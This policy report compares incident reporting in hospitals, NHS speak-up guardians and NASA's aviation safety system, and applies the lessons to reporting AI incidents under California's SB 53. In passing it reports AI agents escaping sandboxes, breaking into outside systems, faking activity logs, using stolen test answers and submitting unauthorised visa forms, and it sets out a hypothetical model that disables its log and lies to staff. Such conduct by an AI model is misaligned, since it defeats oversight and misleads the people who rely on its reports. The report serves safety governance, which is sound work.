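Hospital administrators mostly blamed underreporting on confusion about what to report, but in research on staff, fear is the most common barrier. *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors* (Aljabari and Kadhim, 2021) reviewed 30 studies and found that fear of consequences was the most commonly reported barrier (63%), followed by lack of feedback and the climate at work (27% each). *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* counted 748 mentions of barriers across 110 articles, including 161 of fear, 110 of the reporting process and 92 of the nature of the incident. When the articles specified a fear, it was more often of litigation, blame or judgment than of career damage.

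These counts measure how often researchers encounter a barrier, not how many reports it prevents. Most of the studies that Aljabari and Kadhim reviewed used questionnaires, and people can only give reasons they are aware of. A nurse who never thought of an infection as reportable harm won't say that confusion kept her from reporting it. The administrators were explaining other people's silence and may have preferred to attribute it to confusion rather than fear. Both accounts are probably right about different events. Staff never recognize many events as reportable, and fear affects what they do about the rest.

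An AI company therefore needs both a list of example incidents and a promise not to punish honest mistakes. The list would help staff recognize incidents they would otherwise miss, while the promise would address the fear of punishment that might stop an engineer from reporting a password they know they left exposed.

Near misses seem especially likely to go unreported. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* includes a survey of 229 nurses in Jordan. About half were confident that they knew what counts as a medication error, and about half thought that only serious errors should be reported. At the Kenyan hospital, only 22% of staff said they would consistently document an error that someone caught before it reached the patient.

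Reporting also takes time. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of research on England's National Health Service (NHS), describes focus groups with 52 staff at a provider of mental health and community care. Participants called time the biggest barrier to reporting and resented copying information that other hospital systems already held. Maternity staff in *Beyond the report* complained of complex forms, login problems and having no time set aside for reporting. AI companies should find this easier to fix, because software can fill in the details of a model's run for the engineer.

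### Feedback and anonymity

*Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* collected complaints from 52 people who had filed incident reports. The most common complaint, raised 19 times, was that reports rarely led to concrete changes. Poor sharing of lessons came up 14 times and lack of feedback 12 times, while blame or fear of consequences came up only 7 times. Because any fear these people had didn't stop them from filing at least one report, they can't speak for colleagues who never did. Still, their answers suggest that fear may deter people from filing a first report, and that those who do file may stop reporting if they hear nothing back.

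One midwife in *Beyond the report* had filed many reports, often with recommendations, but could not recall getting a response. Other maternity staff said constructive feedback and visible results strongly motivated them.

This evidence is about what staff want, and doesn't measure how many more reports feedback would bring. A company could measure that with a randomized test like the one for near-miss training, by promising half of its teams a personal reply within a week.

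The evidence on anonymity is just as indirect. Maternity staff said having to give their names discouraged openness, particularly about colleagues' behavior. This fits NAVEX's corporate data, where accusations are more often anonymous than hazard reports. It seems reasonable to offer anonymity for every report but expect it to matter most for accusations.

### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

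Health workers in England can also talk to a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, a local staff member who receives concerns in confidence, presses the organization to respond and makes sure the worker hears back. The role came out of a 2015 review of speaking up in the NHS by Sir Robert Francis, a lawyer. By March 2026, 1,519 registered guardians supported 820 organizations, according to the *Annual Report* (2026) of the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported guardians nationally.

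The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers nine financial years, each running from April to March.

| | 2017/18 | 2022/23 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 25,209 | 37,770 |
| Anonymous | 17.7% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Involving patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Involving perceived detriment for speaking up | 5.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

Seven in eight people who brought a case to a guardian in 2025/26 were willing to tell at least the guardian who they were. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, more than half of reports were anonymous. The reporting route must explain some of this gap, since it is hard to stay anonymous in a conversation, and people who insist on anonymity may avoid guardians. Even so, the guardian system shows that trusted people can receive tens of thousands of confidential reports a year.

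Most of those reports are not about accidents. In 2025/26, 41% of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behavior and 41% involved workers' own safety or wellbeing (a case can fall into several categories). Guardians therefore complement incident reporting but don't replace it. Someone in a similar role at an AI company would probably hear more about a manager who dismisses safety concerns than about a faulty test environment.

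The NHS calls retaliation "detriment". Guardians recorded it in 1,104 cases (2.9%) in 2025/26. As with the retaliation complaints in NAVEX's data, this share does not measure a reporter's risk of retaliation.

Workers' feedback suggests that the problem is increasingly what happens after they speak up. The share who would speak up again fell from 85.3% in 2019/20 to 75.9% in 2025/26. The share answering "no" barely changed, at about 3%, while the share answering "I don't know" more than doubled to 14.3%. The office introduced a new records system in April 2025, which may explain part of the latest rise in "I don't know" answers, and there was only about one response for every four cases. But the much larger NHS staff survey shows a similar pattern. In 2025, 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% trusted their organization to address them.

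Some groups also find the channel harder to use. About 60% of temporary workers in a review by the office felt they had no voice in the NHS, and some feared losing future shifts. Contractors at AI companies are in a similar position. At the Royal Wolverhampton trust, which has more than 17,000 workers, guardians recruited 16 "champions" from different professions to help colleagues reach the guardians. The guardians say doctors now speak up more often and porters have raised problems nobody had heard about. They are describing their own program, but an AI company could try giving a known colleague in each research team the same role at little expense.

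In July 2025 a government-commissioned review of patient safety, led by Penny Dash, recommended abolishing the national office, which closed on June 30, 2026. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements. Guardians remain in place, and NHS England, which runs the health service, now hosts their training and answers their questions. Employers are responsible for publishing their guardians' contact details and for making sure they have the right training. The Care Quality Commission, the health care regulator, checks these arrangements when it inspects NHS trusts. The office's public register of guardians and its independent reviews have ended.

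Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, objects that employers with a poor record on speaking up now have more control over the channel, and that inspections are too infrequent to catch them quickly. It also doubts that NHS England can credibly assess its own performance. The Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts had warned of a "chilling effect" on staff. It is too early to tell whether they were right. The staff survey will be a better guide than the case figures, which may not settle the question because employers now submit the data in place of guardians, and NHS England has paused national collection from general practices and independent providers for 2026/27.

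The charity's objection is a reason for AI companies to have someone outside the company train and support any internal guardian. In 2025/26, guardians called the national office for support 184 times, most often about their own role, including weak backing from leaders or too little time for the work. A guardian at an AI company would need a similar place to call.

### Report counts and accident rates

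A rise in incident reports can be good or bad news, because the number of reports depends on both how much goes wrong and how much of it people report. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* and its earlier study reviewed records and found that the share of patients harmed in American hospitals fell slightly between 2008 and 2018, from 27% to 25%. Over the same period, the number of events that hospitals captured in the two samples rose from 40 to 94. Ten of the 34 administrators in the 2012 study said their own data were sometimes hard to interpret.

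The mix of reports can also mislead. Staff reported every fall and almost no catheter problems, so a hospital that set its priorities by counting reports would spend too much on falls. Administrators worried about this because a fall happens at one moment and is easy to notice, while a blood clot develops slowly. Similarly, an AI company's hotline will probably receive fewer reports about a gradual increase in how often models hide information from their monitors than about a sudden event, such as a model's escape from a test environment.

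Large numbers of minor reports create a different problem, because a hospital may be able to read them all but investigate only a few, which it has to choose carefully. Suppose a hospital gets 10,000 reports a year, about as many as the Japanese one, and each takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If a thorough investigation takes 40 hours, a second person can complete about 40 a year, or one for every 250 reports.

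There is little direct evidence on how such volumes affect learning. *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture* describes a group of acute and long-term care services whose staff filed 3,755 reports in 2016. Accidents such as falls made up 28% of the reports, and only 12 of those accidents happened in acute care. Managers had not yet processed about 7% of all reports. That backlog is modest, but an urgent report could have been waiting behind routine ones.

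Asking staff for fewer minor reports would be a poor solution, since near misses already go unreported and three of the five changes in the 2012 study came from reviewing events together. Triage can send urgent reports to someone who can act the same day, and software can group the rest by type for a monthly review. Grouping works only if everyone classifies events the same way. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that some studies sorted incidents by clinical problem, others by level of harm, and others by whether an individual or the system had failed. An AI company could record all three for each report, so that a harmless failure of a monitoring tool appears alongside serious failures with the same cause.

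## The Aviation Safety Reporting System

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports of mistakes, near misses and hazards from anyone in American aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers had been using it for 23 years when the Institute of Medicine urged American hospitals to collect incident reports in 1999. NASA cannot punish the people who report to it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, but it agrees not to penalize most honest mistakes if the person reports them promptly. Several proposals for reporting AI near misses cite the system as a model.

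### Why the reports go to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the near miss, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

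The FAA started a voluntary reporting program on April 30, 1975. The FAA can suspend a pilot's license, so pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the program. By August it had agreed that NASA, which knew aviation well and had no power over licenses, would receive and analyze the reports. NASA began doing so in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for the system.

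### One report from start to finish

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a pilot's license, describes filing a report after he flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a major California airport. The controller had told him to "remain clear", but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing dramatic happened. Under current rules, a pilot in that position has ten days to send NASA a form, starting from the violation or from when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

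According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts then read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is and whether it needs a full analysis. One may phone the pilot, perhaps to ask exactly which words came through. NASA can do this because a strip at the top of the form has the sender's name and contact details.

The analysts then remove everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else, and combine the report with others of the same event. NASA sends the strip back to the pilot with a date stamp, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. The confidential report is now anonymous, so NASA couldn't reveal the sender even if the FAA asked. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, states that NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality in running the system.

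The returned strip is also the pilot's proof of having filed on time. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the pilot filed within ten days and meets three other conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the necessary skill or qualifications.
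- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

A separate regulation prohibits the FAA from using the report itself as evidence, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

| What the report describes | Does NASA hide the names? | Can the FAA use the report to punish someone? | Can the reporter get the waiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation | Yes | No | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
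| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No | No |
| Accident | No; the report goes to accident investigators and the FAA | Yes | No |
| Crime | No; the report goes to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes | No |

The strip proves only that the pilot filed a report, so a flattering account does not help the pilot in an enforcement case. The waiver is less secure than the ban on using reports because the ban is a binding regulation, while the waiver appears only in the circular, which by its own terms does not have the force of law.

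### How the lessons get back to pilots

If a reported hazard seems likely to affect others, NASA sends an alert, without the reporter's name, to whoever can fix it, but it can't order a fix. In 2023 it sent one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, which agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed the same holding pattern differently and planned to correct them. NASA chose these examples as successes, so we can't infer from them how often alerts lead to changes. In February 2026, NASA issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports it received that month.

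Other reports appear in a public database or in *Callback*, a newsletter that NASA has published since 1979 and now gets over 1.5 million reads a year. Publishing reports is an inexpensive way to address hospital staff's complaint that they hear nothing after reporting. A pilot may never learn what happened to a particular report, but can see every month that NASA reads and uses such reports.

NASA also says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

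### Who reports, and who reads the reports

By April 2026 NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month. February was a little quieter.

| Reporters, February 2026 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53% |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 | 16% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 15% |
| Military and other | 672 | 8% |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 | 3% |
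| Mechanics | 260 | 3% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 3% |

Most of these people did not write to NASA directly. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that justifies collecting the reports, NASA expected about 126,000 a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 (85%) of them from their own reporting programs. The system's volume therefore depends heavily on these programs. Because a typical report comes through an airline, NASA can destroy its own copy but not the airline's.

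AI companies could copy this arrangement. An engineer would fill in one form, and the company's software would send a copy to an outside body, so the company could not ignore the report without an outsider knowing about it. Engineers who want to keep their names from their employer would still need a way to report directly to that body, as about 19,000 people a year do with NASA.

The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, with more than 600 years of aviation experience between them. NASA does not let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

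NASA receives 126,000 reports a year, or about 485 every working day. If the two analysts who read each report spent only five minutes each on it, the reading would take about 80 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten people. NASA therefore sorts every report into broad categories but fully analyzes only some. According to an older, undated InvestigateWest article, NASA fully analyzed 20% of reports with a team of about ten part-time experts.

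An AI version would receive far fewer reports, but it would be harder to find independent people to read them. Many of the people who can interpret a training log work for the companies being reported on, and those who have left may still own shares in them, so excluding current employees would not be enough.

### What the reports can't show

NASA does not verify reports, and people choose whether to send them, so the totals don't measure accident or error rates. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer. Similarly, the small number of reports from controllers doesn't mean they rarely make mistakes, since many of them have a separate reporting program.

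Reports are much better at showing that a hazard exists. One pilot's report that two charts disagree is enough, and anyone can check the charts.

The waiver probably also skews reports toward events in which the sender broke a rule, and away from hazards that put nobody's license at risk. In AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, one of the association's legal advisers writes that he and his colleagues frequently recommend filing because a report can save a pilot from a penalty. Wanting protection doesn't make a pilot's report less useful, though, and many of these pilots might have said nothing without the waiver.

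### AI proposals that follow the aviation model

The idea of reporting AI incidents to a neutral party predates the accidents of 2026. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) suggested that developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party, because a company that reveals its failures is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't reveal theirs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argued that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could reduce companies' fear of being known for unsafe agents.

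The most detailed recent plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and other companies drafted in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names ASRS as an example to follow. Members would report incidents where an AI system broke into someone else's systems or leaked confidential information, along with certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send a first confidential report within four business days and an update on repairs within 90 days.

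SAFE lacks much of what makes the aviation system work. Its members are mainly organizations, so it is unclear where an engineer could report an incident if their employer decided not to. Accascina points out that it has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organizations would run it and governments would only observe. It also has no formal safe harbor, meaning protection from penalties for those who report. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software around an AI agent can serve as its flight recorder. That is a good idea, but aviation uses flight recorders for accident investigation, which it keeps separate from ASRS. NASA's analysts mostly work from people's own accounts, which can explain why someone misheard an instruction or ignored an alarm.

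In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US standards body NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA ask developers to notify the government of incidents in which AI agents overstep their operators' controls. The practices are voluntary. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that they also create channels for near misses, and warns that a candid account of what engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

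*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy institute GovAI, recommends testing safe harbors to encourage early and honest reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that aviation separates the companies that fly, the agency that regulates them and the body that investigates accidents. It argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

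### How far the comparison holds

A waiver of penalties is worth having only if the reporter might otherwise be caught and punished. Pilots know that a controller may have seen their mistake on radar. Justin Philip Flores pointed out in a comment on Accascina's article that nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of what its models do. Suppose a company would face a $10 million fine for an incident. If outsiders have a 60% chance of discovering it, a waiver is worth $6 million on average. If the chance is 5%, the waiver is worth only $500,000, which may be less than the cost of the bad publicity. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would agree to give AI companies immunity after so many escapes.

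Unlike pilots, AI engineers have no license for a regulator to suspend, so a regulator has no such penalty to waive. They fear losing their jobs, being shut out of the industry or facing claims over trade secrets. An AI hotline would need to offer them legal protection against employers to encourage reporting as the waiver does for pilots.

European aviation law offers a partial remedy for companies' weak incentive to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU regulation that makes some reports mandatory and others voluntary, requires the removal of names, and protects people who made honest mistakes. Lawmakers could similarly require AI companies to report while protecting the engineers who supply the facts.

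Hiding the source is the harder problem. Thousands of pilots from many airlines use the same aircraft types and airports, so a report about a taxiway in Los Angeles could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each has its own tools and test environments. If a report described an agent that escaped through a particular kind of server during a particular kind of training, anyone in the field might guess the company, and colleagues might guess the engineer.

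*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing written accounts with categories broad enough that many reports fall into each. This would protect sources better, but another company can't learn what to repair from a category such as "agent exceeded its permissions", and NASA values its reports largely for their written accounts. Trade secrets make the choice harder, since the details that explain a failure may also reveal how a company trains its models.

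A better compromise would be to issue the warning without the details of the incident. If a neutral body heard that test agents had left one another messages on an internal server, it could tell every developer to check whether its own agents can do the same, without saying where or when this happened or how anyone noticed. The body could keep the full account confidential until several companies had reported similar failures, and then publish a combined case. Some readers would still guess the source, particularly for the first warning of a new kind.

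Excluding accidents from confidentiality, as NASA does, would also work badly for AI. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model, given a practice copy of a government form that failed to load, found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The State Department processed none of them. An engineer might call this a near miss because nobody came to harm, or an accident because the model had escaped its limits. Under NASA's rules, a report classed as an accident would go to the authorities with the engineer's name. An AI hotline should pass on accident reports at once but keep the reporter's name confidential, so that nobody has to decide whether an event was an accident before knowing if it is safe to report.

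## Government channels for frontier AI in California and the European Union

Insiders at frontier AI companies can already report some concerns to a government. The European Commission's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Both differ from the aviation system. California's protection depends largely on the reporter's job, and Europe's depends on whether the reporter has seen a breach of the law.

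### Three routes under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

A large developer must run an internal process through which certain employees can report anonymously. It has to give the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. Every quarter it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A company can't send monthly updates to someone it can't identify without a two-way message system, so the law in effect requires one. (OpenAI's January policy has such a system but doesn't promise the updates.)

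Employees can also report to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority. No frontier developer, large or small, may punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. They can call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which serves workers in every industry and refers calls to whichever agency seems responsible.

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a separate reporting form for "critical safety incidents". On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES invites both developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. The law requires the form to cover the incident's date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. Developers must file within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent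 risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| | Internal process | Attorney General or federal authority | OES form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | "Covered employees" of large developers | Covered employees, and other employees who report a violation of law | Developers, who must report, and the public |
| Subject | Catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | The same | Critical safety incidents |
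| Belief the reporter needs | Good faith | Reasonable cause | None stated |
| Duty to respond | Monthly updates | None stated | OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's |

An employee could easily choose the wrong government office. OES has a form for AI incidents, but SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic danger covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to OES. California's general whistleblower law protects reports to any government agency, but only if the employee reasonably believes they reveal a violation. So an employee who uses the OES form to warn of a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. A sentence on the form directing employees to the Attorney General would help.

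### What the definitions cover

A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

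- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is easy to find elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

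Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A company therefore has no duty to report stolen weights under the first kind unless the theft results in death or injury.

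Only the remaining kind of incident can include a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers can't be expected to remember this category when the legislature's own summary omits it. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing on August 10, described SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

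The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test of these definitions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) considered whether it met the deception definition, using information public in July. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI, but they might have just been using every available means to solve the task. The exclusion for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill and apparently not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

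OES was firmer. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception stronger than it looked in July, but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

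Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an event involved deception, or showed a greater risk to the public, until someone investigates. A law that requires reports only of events already known to be serious will miss many early warnings, a problem hospitals had even with much simpler rules.

Testimony at the August hearing gave an example of how one company's near-miss report can help another find its own incidents. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted her company to search 141,000 of its own test logs, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into real organizations' systems through test environments mistakenly connected to the internet. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.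 OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, and a company may choose not to publish the next incident.

### Three witnesses to one near miss

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is using an unreleased model to write code. The model turns off a log of its actions, contacts an outside server and gives staff a false explanation for the missing log. Staff stop it within an hour, nobody is hurt, and managers decide not to tell the state. Three people know what happened: an employee who evaluates models for catastrophic risks, an employee who maintains the servers, and a contractor hired to test the model's safeguards.

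The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee and can go to the Attorney General on the first day, even if the company has broken no law. To be protected, the evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. One near miss may not be enough, because several more things would have to go wrong before a missing log led to 50 casualties. The anonymous internal process requires only good faith. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that someone who reports in good faith without reasonable cause has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them and retaliates.

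The infrastructure engineer's position is much less clear. LawAI explains that "covered employee" could, on a broad reading, include anyone who works on information security, because the whistleblower chapter counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. On a narrow reading, it could include only the safety team, or even only those members who handle catastrophic risks. The engineer would then be protected only for reporting a suspected violation of law.

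If the deception qualifies as a critical safety incident, the company has 15 days to report it, so on day 3 it has not yet missed the deadline. If the company still hasn't reported it by day 16, the engineer can report the missed deadline. The engineer may also be able to act sooner, because large developers must publish a safety framework and failing to follow it violates SB 53. If the company promised in its framework to suspend any model that tampers with its monitoring, and managers left this one running, the engineer can report that violation immediately.

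This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. When a company breaks a precise promise, every employee can safely report it, but a promise to "take appropriate steps" leaves them little to report. Anyone assessing a framework should therefore ask which events would clearly breach it.

The contractor has the weakest position because neither SB 53 nor the general whistleblower law covers people who are not employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee, but relying on that argument would be risky. The contractor can fill in the OES form as a member of the public, but SB 53 doesn't stop the company from ending the contract, and the law's ban on silencing clauses applies only to covered employees. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to an official would help only if the contractor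 suspected a violation, and it doesn't protect anyone's job.

| | Safety evaluator | Infrastructure engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee? | Almost certainly | Unclear | No |
| Protected for warning the Attorney General about a lawful catastrophic danger? | Yes, with reasonable cause | Only if covered | No |
| Protected for reporting a violation of SB 53 to the state? | Yes | Yes | Not unless a court treats them as an employee |
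| Can use the internal process? | Yes | Most likely, for violations of law | No right to |
| Can use the OES form? | Yes, but protected only for reporting a violation | The same | Yes, without protection |

The contractor's safest course may be to tell the evaluator, who can then make the report. This works only if the two know and trust each other, and it leaves the investigator with a secondhand account of the log's disappearance. An outside evaluator from a group like METR would have the same problem as the contractor.

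### The argument over the limits

Critics say the law protects whistleblowers less than it appears to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. LawAI is more positive and credits the law with letting employees report misleading safety statements and breaches of safety frameworks for the first time. Its main complaint is that the reporting threshold appears to exclude a danger likely to kill 49 people, while New York protects employees who warn of significant harm to even one person. The single-incident rule could also exclude a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate places at different times. A cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count under the heading for cyberattacks, however large it is.

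The penalty is also small. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Most of the deterrent has to come from the employee's own lawsuit, where SB 53 is fairly strong. Once an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the effect on colleagues who might speak up when deciding whether to do so. If the employee wins, the court can also make the company pay their lawyer's fees.

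Some of the limits have a reasonable purpose. LawAI accepts that people responsible for handling serious incidents will tend to make better-informed reports. OES told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it as a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. It was a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack.

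These arguments justify narrow duties for companies much better than they justify narrow protection for people. If companies had to report every odd test result, OES might be overwhelmed with filings and companies might test less. Protecting contractors from dismissal creates no filing duty. It could lead to more mistaken reports, as the SEC's experience suggests, but triage can deal with those, and a contractor may be the only person who saw what happened. The fear that insiders will leak trade secrets is also a weak reason to exclude contractors, since SB 53 protects disclosures only to a short list of recipients.

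The meaning of "covered employee" is unsettled. Regulations could have clarified it, but Wiener told colleagues when presenting the late changes that the Attorney General would no longer have the power to issue regulations, according to a CalMatters transcript. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends updates to some definitions each year, but not to this one. Until the legislature amends the law or a court rules on the term, employees have to guess whether they are covered. A company could remove much of the doubt by telling its technical staff and contractors in writing that it will treat all of them as covered.

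OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### What happens to a report in California

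The public cannot use the state's Public Records Act to obtain incident reports sent to OES or reports from covered employees. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Among employee reports, the exemption applies only to those from *covered* employees, so the infrastructure engineer would have to rely on other exemptions.

Although reports are kept secret from the public, the Attorney General and OES may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't include the reporter's identity in this list, though it does protect it in the Attorney General's yearly summary. An office that wants insiders to trust it should promise to remove names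 before passing a report on.

The public doesn't yet know how many reports either office has received. The law requires OES and the Attorney General to produce yearly summaries, beginning on January 1, 2027, with anonymized totals of the reports they have reviewed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

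The first summaries will be hard to interpret. OES will count the incidents it has reviewed, but it doesn't have to review reports from the public. The Attorney General will count reports from covered employees, so a tip from a contractor may not appear in either summary. A total of zero could mean that there were no incidents, that companies decided none qualified, or that employees didn't know where to report. If there is one incident, readers may guess which company it involved, because in January 2026 LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large enough to face the full set of duties. The summaries would be more useful if both offices also published how many reports they received, including those they set aside, and how long they took to answer.

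The staff who read the reports need to understand frontier models, and there is little public evidence on how many do. OES runs its portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which shares threat information and coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks. That experience would help with a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but less with a dispute over whether a model deceived its evaluators. In August the California Governor's Office (2026) announced an AI cyber defense program to help agencies and infrastructure operators detect and respond to attacks, which is a different task from judging a developer's safety tests.

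The state also gets some of its AI skills from the companies it oversees. Guru testified that Anthropic had launched a program of credits and training for state and local governments in June, and that the state's security staff had used Anthropic's models to find 40 vulnerabilities. This may well make California safer, but an insider at Anthropic might reasonably ask whether the people who read a report about the company also depend on its help.

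*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. In November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, California still had to decide how to triage incident information, according to the report. One of the report's contributors, Michael Chen, now works at OES, so the office has at least some specialist knowledge.

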